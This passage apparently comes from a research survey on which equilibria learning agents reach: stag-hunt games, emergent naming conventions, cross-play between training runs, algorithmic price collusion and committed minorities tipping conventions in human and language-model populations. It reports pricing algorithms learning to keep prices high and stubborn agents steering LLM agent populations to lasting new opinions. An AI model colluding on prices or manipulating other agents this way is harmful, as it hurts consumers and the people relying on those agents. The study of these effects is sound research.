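| Weihs and colleagues | 5, −1, 1 | 33% | Stag |
| Weihs and colleagues | 5, −2, 1 | 43% | Stag |
| Weihs and colleagues | 5, −3, 1 | 50% | Plants |
| Tang and colleagues | 5, −2, 2 | 57% | Apples |
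| Slumbers and colleagues | 5, −2, 2 | 57% | Stag |

The threshold does not reliably predict whether agents settle on stag. Agents missed stag in the game where it should have been easiest to reach, and two experiments with the same rewards had opposite results. The experiments differed in several ways. Tang and colleagues trained two separate networks at the same time and gave them lists of coordinates as input. Slumbers and colleagues trained each new policy against a frozen copy of the previous one and gave it the whole grid as input. Neither experiment shows which difference led to the opposite results.

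Some of Peysakhovich and Lerer's other games show more directly how early exploration shifts the basins of attraction. When the stag ran away from the agents instead of chasing them, they never learned to hunt it, because random movement seldom brought both of them to it at once. In a game about waiting for plants to ripen, the time plants spent unripe affected how often agents moving at random came across ripe ones, and so how easily they learned to wait, even though it didn't change either equilibrium's payoff.

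So the direction of the penalty's effect carries over from small games, but the threshold does not. In a two-action game, a softmax learner usually starts by hunting half the time. An untrained network on a grid starts by moving at random, and how often it makes a joint catch depends on the size of the grid and how the stag moves. A forecaster could run untrained agents and count how often they obtain each reward.

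### Shared names among neural agents

The naming game assumes that agents fail whenever they use different names, but a neural network may have enough capacity to learn a different vocabulary for each partner. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In their game, a speaker sees several colours or images and sends one of 100 symbols to identify a target, which the listener must then pick out.

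In the main version, agents took turns as speaker and listener. Listeners learned partly by imitation, which made them more likely to use the speaker's symbol for the same target later. A second version left out imitation. In a third, half the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. Each population had 10 agents and played two million rounds, with 10 runs per version. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen agents would use the same symbol for the same target.

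| Images | Both roles, with imitation: success / agreement | Both roles, no imitation: success / agreement | Fixed roles: success / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 99.1% / 93.2% | 99.5% / 76.5% | 97.4% / 5.8% |
| Named objects | 99.6% / 94.1% | 99.1% / 53.8% | 97.9% / 1.6% |
| Faces | 97.4% / 82.7% | 98.6% / 68.4% | 88.5% / 13.8% |
| Everyday scenes | 96.5% / 81.9% | 97.9% / 66.5% | 82.6% / 10.1% |

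With fixed roles, agents communicated well without a shared convention, because each listener learned the private vocabulary of every speaker. Taking turns as speaker and listener was the main reason agents came to agree. Imitation then raised agreement by 14 to 40 percentage points, but lowered success by up to 1.4 points on three of the four datasets. Giving imitation more weight lowered success further. On faces, five times the weight raised agreement from 82.7% to 87.3% but lowered success from 97.4% to 89.3%.

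Population size hardly affected agreement. After about the same number of rounds per agent, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all agreed about 91% to 92% of the time on named objects, while success fell from 99.0% to 95.9%. Batching, a common practice in deep learning, did more harm, lowering both agreement and success when pairs played many rounds before each update.

Shared names also helped newcomers. Toquebiau and colleagues added an untrained listener to populations of 100 agents that had learned to name colours. The listener needed about 10,000 rounds to understand populations trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 to understand those trained with imitation at full weight.

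These results concern agreement within a population. The symbols have no meaning at first, so nothing in the game favours one over another, and separate populations should settle on different vocabularies.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

Runs of the same program differ in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices. Researchers can check whether runs reached different conventions by pairing agents from different runs, a test called cross-play. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes cross-play with a matrix whose entry Xᵢⱼ is the joint reward when policy i plays with policy j. If pairs score well within each run but badly across runs, the runs have reached incompatible conventions. High scores across runs are harder to interpret, because an adaptable agent may be able to follow several conventions.

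Lerer and Peysakhovich used this test on a traffic game in which ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. In some of their 20 runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others they learned to drive on the right. An agent from one kind of run did worse when placed with nine agents from the other kind. Samples of 20 moves from an existing group were enough to teach a new agent which side that group drove on.

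In another of their games, a speaker could use any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and speakers and listeners from separate runs could not communicate.

The theory of basins explains the difference between these games and the stag hunt. Left and right are mirror images, so their basins are the same size and the seed can determine which one the agents learn. In the stag hunt, nearly all untrained networks seem to start in the same basin, which would explain why none of the 40 runs converged on stag.

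A game can have several equilibria without the result depending on the seed. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) ran each algorithm from 50 seeds on several families of games in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver responds. Convergence depended on the seed for every algorithm in only one family, whose games have several equilibria in which all types of sender choose the same message. It did not vary this way in games with several equilibria in which different types send different messages. Comparisons of learning rules also need to control for the seed, and Shcherbinin and colleagues did this in their neural tests by starting every method from the same weights.

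Runs can also agree on some conventions and differ on others. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared agents from five seeds in a card game where players give each other hints. The agents relied about equally on the common conventions. They differed widely in rare situations, each covering less than 1% of plays. In one of these, the measured strength of a convention ranged from 14 to 45 percentage points.

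A shared target can prevent training runs from settling on different conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested all 25 pairings of driving agents from five seeds, and the agents did about as well with agents from other runs as with their own. The tested agents were those that best combined success and realism. Rewarding realistic driving probably steers every run towards the same convention, and nothing in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game did this.

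Language models can supply such a target from what they already know. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), different models wrote programs to play cooperative games, and these programs mostly worked well together. In the card game Hanabi, a program written by Claude Fable scored 14.87 when paired with a bot that follows human conventions, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 5.19 with the same bot. When Claude Fable was also given a description of the conventions, its score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot achieves with a copy of itself. The conventions that agents like these already know may be more useful for predicting their behavior than the payoffs or the seed.

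## Cooperation, defection and price collusion in repeated games

Agents that meet the same partner many times can respond to what it did before. This gives them many more equilibria to settle on than they would have in a single round. It also raises the worry that programs setting prices for rival firms might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with these payoffs:

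| Payoff to an agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

Now suppose the agents play round after round, and a payoff one round later counts for γ times as much as a payoff now. The discount factor γ can also stand for the chance that the game continues. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, but so is grim trigger if the agents are patient enough. With one round of memory, an agent playing grim trigger cooperates if both agents cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. An agent that defects against grim trigger gains 1 at once and then loses 3 in every later round, a loss worth 3γ/(1−γ) today, so cooperating is better if γ exceeds 1/4.

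The same kind of threat can support many other arrangements. For example, the agents could both cooperate in even rounds and both defect in odd ones, averaging 2.5 each, with permanent defection as the penalty for breaking the pattern. The folk theorem generalises this. Each agent can guarantee itself a minimum payoff, 1 in this game, whatever its partner does. If the agents are patient enough, every combination of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each agent more than its minimum can arise in an equilibrium.

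Limiting agents to short memories reduces the number of equilibria but can still leave more than one. With one round of memory, a strategy specifies what to do after each of four possible rounds, which makes 16 strategies and 256 pairs of them. At most three pairs are equilibria: both agents always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win–stay, lose–shift, which cooperates whenever the two agents did the same thing in the last round.

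### Pricing algorithms that learned to charge more

Two competing firms face much the same dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if prices stay high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. If one undercut the other, a temporary price war followed, and then prices gradually returned to their former level.

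Later studies have reused the design. Each algorithm chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.92. It remembers both firms' last prices, so it has to learn the value of 15 prices in each of 225 situations, or 3,375 values in all. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the usual measure of the result, the collusion index:

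(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

It is 0 when firms earn what they would in a one-round equilibrium and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the training and then applied a form of cross-play. Algorithms that had trained together had an index of 0.669. When the researchers paired algorithms from separate runs and switched learning off, the index fell to 0.134. Each pair had apparently developed its own way of keeping prices high, which worked poorly with new partners. The test does not rule out collusion between algorithms from separate runs, because Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did return to high prices with new partners after tens of thousands of further periods of learning.

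The main objection to treating these results as a warning is that the learning takes too long. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel concluded in *Artificial Collusion* in 2022 that there was "no immediate reason for alarm". In the version published in 2026, they argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. If a firm changes its price every hour, 10,000 periods take more than a year, and if it does so once a day, they take 27 years. *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm.

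*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the delay. An algorithm has to try every price in every situation, so it spends a long time choosing prices at random. Its rival cannot learn to collude during that time, because an opponent that prices at random does not punish undercutting.

The best evidence against this objection comes from actual markets. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by 28% after enough stations had adopted pricing algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites field evidence that such collusion takes a couple of years to develop, which is about as long as it takes people and well within a firm's planning horizon. However, the petrol data cannot confirm the simulations, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025)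 finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Q-learning threatens consumers, but it does not rule out collusion by faster learners.

### Equilibrium or unfinished learning

Researchers also disagree about why the simulated prices are high. The algorithms may have reached a collusive equilibrium of the repeated game, or they may have stopped exploring too early to discover that undercutting is profitable. High prices should persist with further learning under the first explanation but not under the second.

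Some algorithms with no memory charge high prices. The threat of punishment cannot explain this, because these algorithms have no record of being undercut and so cannot retaliate. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that this kind of collusion is certain to end eventually if the algorithms explore enough, although it can last a long time first.

Several studies have found that whether pricing algorithms collude depends heavily on how they explore and update their estimates. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reports that Q-learners with a high enough exploration rate do not collude. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes work by Asker and colleagues in which collusion broke down when exploration favoured low prices. Asker and colleagues also traced high prices to the way a Q-learner revises its estimate only for the action it has just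 taken, so that its estimates for other prices can be long out of date. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes their simulations and a proof that collusion does not occur if the algorithms revise all their estimates together.

These findings support the view that much of the simulated collusion occurs because the agents have not finished learning, but the findings do not explain all of it. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) describes how cooperation can persist even when agents keep exploring and learning, because it withstands the resulting fluctuations.

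### Local convergence and the missing basins

Whether learning can reach a collusive equilibrium is now mostly settled. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) proves a version of the folk theorem for learning agents that remember a fixed number of recent rounds. The result covers Q-learning and a family of rules that includes gradient ascent and the replicator dynamics.

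The first part of the proof shows that, for patient agents with long enough memories, every combination of payoffs that the folk theorem allows is close to the payoffs of some strict equilibrium. Strict here means that an agent loses by deviating after any history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows the equilibrium. Earlier constructions did not quite have this property, and making each punishment one round longer provides it. The second part shows that if agents start close enough to any of these equilibria and take small enough steps, they stay with it or converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

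The theorem that Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove is too weak to support their conclusion that collusion is an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning. If the one-round competitive equilibrium is strict, charging the competitive price in every round is also a strict equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theorem gives competition a basin of attraction too. The theorem does not establish how large each basin is, and a basin could be so small that untrained agents almost never start in it. The paper names the size of the basins as an open problem and notes that it could be used to predict which equilibrium agents reach.

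Possnig (2024) studies when the competitive outcome is stable for learning algorithms in markets where firms choose how much to produce and producing less raises the price. If the algorithms observe only the last period's price, whether they can learn the competitive outcome depends solely on how profits vary with output in a single period. Possnig also constructs a richer signal under which they never learn it, even in markets where they would have learned it from the price alone. They may instead learn to produce little in one state and to punish with high output in the other.

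The sequel, *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), derives necessary and sufficient conditions for firms that compete on price. Market conditions and the information that algorithms receive jointly determine whether competition or collusion emerges, so a forecaster cannot predict the outcome from demand and costs alone. Possnig uses the results to assess policies that would limit the data pricing algorithms may use or require competition among the companies that supply the algorithms.

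*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) examines the very long run, after exploration has had time to move agents between basins. In its model, agents form beliefs about one another's strategies, play a near-best reply for a while, and then test those beliefs against what they saw. An agent whose belief passes the test may still replace it, with probability ξ^V, where ξ is a small number and V is the agent's expected payoff (or an increasing function of it). Agents with higher expected payoffs therefore explore less.

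The agent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to disrupt any arrangement. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and the two agents get 3 and 1 at one equilibrium but 2 each at another. An agent getting 1 explores once in 100 tests, while an agent getting 2 explores once in 10,000. As ξ goes to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at equilibria where the lowest payoff is as high as possible.

This implies collusion among firms that repeatedly choose output. Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately, every stochastically stable outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than the lowest competitive profit. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Longer memory never lowers the least profitable firm's profit in these outcomes and may raise it.

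This need not contradict the finding that exploration destroys collusion, because agents in that case explore heavily whatever they earn, while here they explore less as profits rise. Bergin and Lipman's argument about error rates that vary between equilibria applies here almost exactly. The objection about waiting times also applies, since the result holds in the limit where exploration vanishes.

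### How fast agents revise their policies

Developers often make agents revise their behaviour gradually to keep training stable. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the speed of revision can also determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

In their algorithm, agents play in batches. During a batch, each agent keeps its policy fixed and estimates the value of each action against its partner's current policy, allowing for its own continued exploration. At the end of the batch, it usually moves the Q-values that govern its behaviour a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates, but with some probability it leaves them unchanged. If α is 1, the agent switches to its new best reply at once, but if α is small, the switch may take many batches.

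Martucci and colleagues prove that in any weakly acyclic game, the algorithm reaches an equilibrium with probability as close to one as desired if the batches are large enough. To find out which equilibrium it reaches, they simplify the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that agents see only whether both cooperated in the last round. Each agent then has four strategies (always defect, grim trigger, always cooperate, and the reverse of grim trigger), which gives 16 possible starting pairs.

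The discount factor and the exploration rate determine which equilibria exist. Suppose that agents choose at random 20% of the time and that the payoffs are 5, 4, 1 and 0, as above. The formulas then give three regimes:

- If γ is below about 0.34, the only equilibrium is for both agents to always defect, because they care too little about future cooperation.
- If γ is between about 0.34 and 0.96, grim trigger is an equilibrium as well.
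- If γ is above about 0.96, always defecting is again the only equilibrium.

The last regime is surprising because patience normally helps cooperation. It arises because a grim-trigger partner that explores will occasionally cooperate by accident after a defection, and if the other agent cooperates in the same round, both return to cooperating. A very patient agent's best reply to grim trigger is therefore to always cooperate while it waits for such an accident, and the best reply to that is to always defect. Without exploration, the two thresholds would be 0.25 and 1, and this regime would disappear.

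The revision speed α matters only in the middle regime. If agents switch immediately, they reach grim trigger from a quarter of random starts, because the first agent to revise responds to its partner's current strategy, and grim trigger is the best reply only to itself, one of the four strategies. Martucci and colleagues prove that with gradual revision the share lies between 1/16 and 3/4. The lower bound corresponds to the one starting pair out of 16 in which both agents already play grim trigger.

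To see what changes the share within this range, suppose that one agent starts by always defecting and the other plays grim trigger. Each would do better to copy the other, so the outcome depends on which agent changes first. An agent changes strategy when the gap between its Q-values for defecting and cooperating, in the situation where both have just cooperated, changes sign. In the limit of very slow revision, this gap moves towards its target at a rate equal to its distance from the target. An agent with more to gain from changing has a more distant target, so its gap tends to cross zero sooner.

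If exploration is close to zero, the defector would gain 3γ/(1−γ) − 1 by cooperating, while the grim-trigger agent would gain 1 by defecting. Treating the initial gaps as evenly spread gives the following chances that the pair ends at grim trigger:

| Discount factor γ | Defector's gain from cooperating | Chance of grim trigger if agents switch at once | Chance if they revise very slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
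| 0.3 | 0.29 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 56 | 50% | 99% |

Slow revision thus favours defection in this pair when γ is below 0.4 and cooperation when γ is above 0.4. Slow revision amplifies whichever change of strategy offers the larger gain.

Martucci and colleagues could derive only bounds on grim trigger's basin over all 16 starting pairs. As agents become very patient and exploration becomes very rare, even the lower bound rises for some payoffs to as much as 3/8, which is 1.5 times the basin under immediate switching. The researchers also simulated 2,000 runs for each combination of settings. In one combination, slow revision enlarged the basin by close to 150%, to roughly three fifths of starts. The formula for the mixed pair remained a good guide for values of α up to about one half.

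Changing α does not affect the payoffs, the equilibria or the best replies, so an audit of pricing software that examined only those would miss the cause. However, the evidence comes from a very small game, and nobody has yet shown that differences in Q-values predict the outcome in a realistic market.

### Small batches

The simulations above assume that agents estimate the value of each action perfectly, as they would with infinitely large batches. Real batches are finite, and the resulting noise can also change the outcome. Martucci and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Barfuss and Meylahn of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory, in which learning from finite batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes compared with the noise-free limit.

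A plausible reason smaller batches favour cooperation here is that errors in the estimates sometimes move a pair of agents out of defection's basin of attraction, much as lucky pairings helped Robson and Vega-Redondo's agents. A designer cannot assume that smaller batches will have the same effect in other games.

Batch size is especially easy to overlook. A team might enlarge its batches simply to use its hardware better, and unintentionally affect how much its agents cooperate. Meta-MAPG, by contrast, raised cooperation in the same game by design.

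### Choosing whom to play with

Agents that can leave their partners have another way to punish defection. Russell and colleagues analysed softmax policy gradient learners in a large population playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent earns b if its partner cooperates, plus c if the agent itself defects. Under the rule they call Out-for-Tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, the learner draws a new partner at random.

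With two rounds per episode, the advantage of cooperating has a simple form. Defecting earns an extra c in each round. Cooperating in the first round means keeping a partner that cooperated, and such partners are more cooperative than average. If agents differ in how likely they are to cooperate, with variance V across the population, this raises the next partner's expected cooperation by exactly V. Learning therefore moves towards cooperation if

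bV > 2c.

If all agents are alike, V is zero and changing partners brings no benefit. Since the variance of a probability is at most 1/4, b must also be more than eight times c. Longer episodes relax this requirement because a good partnership lasts longer.

The opposite rule, which keeps pairs together only if both defected, produces the same condition. A defector then risks staying paired with another defector, while a cooperator always gets a new partner. If pairs always stay together or always separate, however, an agent's action doesn't affect whom it meets next, and the whole population learns to defect.

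Russell and colleagues checked the theory with 30 simulations of 1,000 agents, using b = 3 and c = 0.1. Under each selective rule, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. For these payoffs, the condition requires a variance above 0.067, but the initial distribution had a variance of only 0.05. Random differences in what the agents experienced probably added the remaining variance.

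The learning rate affects how quickly such differences build up. In another test, Russell and colleagues started every agent with the same 50% chance of cooperating and varied only the learning rate. With a low rate, the agents' policies stayed close together and followed the average incentive, which favours defection. With a higher rate, chance experiences pushed the agents apart, and a cluster of cooperators formed.

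## How hard it is to overturn an established convention

How stable a convention is in a population of agents depends on how many of them must change before the rest follow. This number is the depth of the convention's basin of attraction. The basin's size is not enough to tell whether the convention will last.

Researchers usually measure how hard a convention is to overturn by placing a committed minority in the population that uses it. These agents always use a different convention. Because they never switch back, researchers don't have to wait a long time for enough random mistakes to happen at once.

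In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and 3, suppose that a share c of a stag-hunting population commits to hare and everyone else plays a best reply to the current shares. The others keep hunting stag as long as 1 − c is above 3/4, so they switch to hare if more than 25% of the population commits to it. To end a hare convention, more than 75% must commit to stag. The depth of stag's basin equals its size in this game, since the basin also covers 25% of starting points.

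### Why a tenth can be enough

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) found that a committed minority of about 10% of the population can overturn an established name in a naming game. With best-replying agents, the minority should have to be at least half the population, because each agent uses whichever of two equally good names is more common.

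The model is the usual naming game with only two names, so each agent holds A, B or both. At the start, everyone uses B except the agents committed to A. The rules are the same for both names, so without committed agents each name's basin of attraction covers half of the starting points. Yet if more than 9.8% of a large population is committed to A, everyone ends up using A.

The threshold is lower in the naming game because every conversation has an effect, whereas best-repliers ignore the committed agents until there are enough of them to make the other action better. A B-user who hears A from a committed agent holds both names afterwards. It has a 50% chance of saying A the next time it speaks, so it begins to spread A too. Other agents can convert it back to B, but the committed agents never switch.

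According to the solution of the model's equations, a population just below the threshold settles into a state where about 10% of agents are committed to A, another 10% use only A, 16% hold both names and 65% use only B. A then makes up 27% of the names agents say. With slightly more committed agents, this state no longer exists and A takes over.

A committed minority below the threshold can still overturn a convention by chance. Xie and colleagues found that the average time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the population, whereas for a minority above the threshold it grows only logarithmically. A small committed group is therefore a real risk to a convention among 20 agents but almost no risk to one among 20,000.

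The threshold also depends on how often the committed agents communicate. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), some agents communicate more often than others. Overturning the consensus took only about a tenth as many committed agents when they were highly active as when they were chosen at random. Divisions between communities made a consensus harder to overturn.

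### Groups of people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, and did not know the size of the group. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

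The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. None of the five smaller minorities succeeded, and the largest of them was 21% of its group. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other participants in these groups were using the new name. All five larger minorities, the smallest of which was 25%, won over most of their group. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

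Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold near this value from a model in which people remember their recent interactions and choose the name that would have paid best. With a memory of 12 interactions, the threshold in large populations is 24.3%. Limited memory explains why it is not 50%. If x is the share of choices that use the new name and c is the committed share, the population can rest only where

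x = c + (1 − c)·f(x),

with f(x) for the chance that the new name makes up most of a person's last 12 observations, counting a tie as half. When c is below about 24%, this equation has a solution with x below one third, where a few people have switched by chance but the rest hold firm. Above 24%, the only solution is for everyone to switch.

The same calculation makes the stag convention look much more fragile. If agents judge by their last 12 partners, the committed share needed to end the stag convention falls from 25% to about 4%, because a stag hunter who has met four hare hunters among those 12 does better to switch. The share needed to end the hare convention falls from 75% to about 53%. A designer who has steered agents to the better equilibrium should therefore check how much evidence each agent uses.

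Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, longer memories raise the threshold, though it stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 interactions. A bias towards the established name raises it only slightly. The experiment is strong evidence that tipping points exist in groups of people, but it used only ten groups and one kind of task, so it provides little evidence of where they lie in other settings.

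### Language models

Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with language models in their naming game. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one of two letters, Q or M, and then added committed agents, who always chose the other letter. In all four models, populations that started with empty memories settled on one letter more often than the other. This stronger letter also took more committed agents to overturn.

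The thresholds ranged from 2% to 67%. The lowest was for a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, where 2% is a single agent. The highest, for Llama 2, is a majority of the population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, so their agreement on that letter was never stable. For three of the four models, the researchers counted only changes within 30 population rounds, so smaller committed groups might have succeeded with more time.

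Why thresholds vary so much is clearer in a simpler setting. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents a list of everyone else's current opinions and asked which of two opinions they supported. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. If m is the lead of the first opinion, from −1 to 1, the chance that an agent picks that opinion closely follows

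P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h measures its own bias. Both opinions can be stable only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough.

The formula also gives the tipping point, which is the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a consensus. When β is 2 and the model has no bias, this is about 16% of the whole population. A bias of 0.1 towards the established opinion raises it to 22%, and the same bias towards the challenger lowers it to 10%. If the bias towards the challenger exceeds 0.27, the consensus collapses without any stubborn agents, as consensus on the weaker letter did in Llama 3.1 populations.

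De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and the predicted tipping points tracked the observed ones closely. Either opinion could be stable for about 60% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely. If that trend continues, more capable models will be able to sustain more conventions that go against their own biases.

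In Bin Tareaf's study of small open models, six committed agents in a population of 24 Qwen3-32B agents overturned an established name in 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent. Bin Tareaf warns that this is one run of one model, chosen because it converges, and presents it as an illustration rather than as evidence. Of twelve models, seven had a measurable threshold. Two of these tipped with a committed minority of 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. Two other models kept their convention against every minority tested, up to 40%. The figures are coarse because the study tested only a few sizes of minority, but they are a good reason not to apply the human range to language models.

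### Where the committed agents sit

In all the language-model tests above, any agent could meet or observe any other. Passaro and colleagues also measured thresholds on networks of 10,000 simulated agents. The table gives the median threshold across pairs of words when the committed agents are placed at random in the network. It excludes cases where the established word collapsed by itself.

| Model | Established word | Anyone can meet anyone | Four neighbours each |
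|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Stronger | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Weaker | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Stronger | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weaker | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Stronger | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Weaker | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | Stronger | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weaker | 26.2% | 10.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, testing a convention in a population where anyone can meet anyone clearly overstates how robust it would be on a sparse network. This is probably because some agents on a sparse network have several committed neighbours by chance. If 12% of agents are committed and everyone has four neighbours, about 7% of agents have at least two committed neighbours. These agents can switch early and then influence their other neighbours. By contrast, Llama 3.1's stronger words were harder to overturn on sparse networks.

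Position matters even more when some agents have many more contacts than others. On the most uneven network, Passaro and colleagues found a median threshold of 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. The order was the same for every model and pair of words. This fits Mistry and colleagues' result about highly active agents, because well-connected agents take part in far more interactions.

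### Stability, steering and manipulation

A convention that survives one challenge may still give way to another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used four open models to measure how large a committed group must be to move a consensus from one word to another, testing every ordered pair in a set of eight words for emotions. In DeepSeek populations, 3% of agents were enough for one switch, but reversing it took more than 63%. For some pairs, no committed group of any size could change the consensus. The difficulty of overturning a convention therefore depends on the convention, its rival and the model, so a developer has to test each plausible rival.

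A population that resists a direct change of convention can sometimes change in two steps, first to a third convention that is easier to reach and then to the new one. Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total commitment than the direct change, but testing only direct challenges would miss those that did.

The effects can also outlast the intervention. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 Gemma 3 agents discussing how to define gender, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On energy policy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present, because the model's bias left just one stable outcome. An outsider with temporary access can therefore do lasting damage, but only if the population has a second stable convention. After such a change, each agent may still give its usual answer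 when questioned alone.

Developers can use the same mechanism to correct a bad convention without retraining the agents. It works best when the model favours the better convention, since a small committed group can then start the change and leave. If the model favours the bad convention, the group may have to be very large, and the population may drift back. Flint and colleagues suggest that intermediate conventions could help here too, but they found that a badly timed intervention can leave the population on a convention that nobody intended.

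These experiments all used populations built from a single model, and almost all the conventions were equally rewarding. Little is known about how committed minorities fare in populations that mix models. Flint and colleagues expect thresholds to shift when the mix of models changes, so a convention that was secure at launch could become easy to overturn after a routine upgrade to some agents.

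## Can the outcome be computed before training?

To forecast where learning agents will settle, a developer needs to know the payoffs, the learning rule, the distribution of starting points, the amount of noise, who meets whom and how long training lasts. A full-scale trial run includes all of these automatically, but it takes as much compute as the training. Methods that use less compute replace some of these factors with assumptions, and their forecasts can be far off for agents that do not fit those assumptions.

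### A random walk on the preference graph

*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) uses a random walk on the preference graph to calculate how likely play is to end in each sink equilibrium, a group of action combinations with no profitable way out. At each combination, the walk follows one of the outgoing arrows, with a probability proportional to how much payoff the agent changing its action would gain. The walk stops when it reaches a sink.

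Ties complicate the calculation, because an agent can also make a change that leaves its payoff the same. Hakim and colleagues give such changes a vanishingly small probability and proceed as follows:

1. Merge each sink into a single end point.
2. Find any group of combinations that the walk can leave only through a tie. The walk stays there so long that it forgets where it entered, so merge the group into one point. Weight each exit by how often the walk is in a position to take it.
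3. Repeat step 2 until no such groups remain, then delete the remaining ties.
4. For each sink, solve hᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼhⱼ, where hᵢ is the chance of reaching that sink from combination i and pᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from i to j. Set h to 1 at that sink and to 0 at the others.

The running time grows no faster than the number of arrows to the power 4/3. The size of the payoff table limits which games can be analyzed. Hakim and colleagues experimented with random games of 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions per player, but a game with 12 of each would have almost nine trillion combinations of actions, far too many for the laptop they used.

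The walk also has to start from a definite combination of actions, whereas most learners start with probabilities. For those learners, Hakim and colleagues draw starting points at random and simulate a learning rule in which each step moves the agents a little towards their best replies and adds random noise. They stop when the running distribution of outcomes is within 1% of its final value. This shows that the simulation ran long enough to give a steady answer, but it does not test the walk, because they did not compare the walk's probabilities with the simulated ones.

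*Preference graphs* (2025) presents a distribution over sinks as a solution to equilibrium selection, but notes that the concept of a sink needs refining. For example, a sink can include actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Biggar and Papadimitriou's counterexample adds another problem, because if one attractor contains two sinks, the walk divides a single long-run outcome into two.

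### α-Rank

An earlier method, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *α-Rank*, ranks trained agents such as versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Each "action" is a whole agent, and the payoffs can be win rates from matches. The method imagines a population of m individuals for each player, all using the same action until a rare mutant appears. The mutant's action then either takes over or dies out before the next mutant arrives. If it pays Δ more than the current action, it takes over with probability

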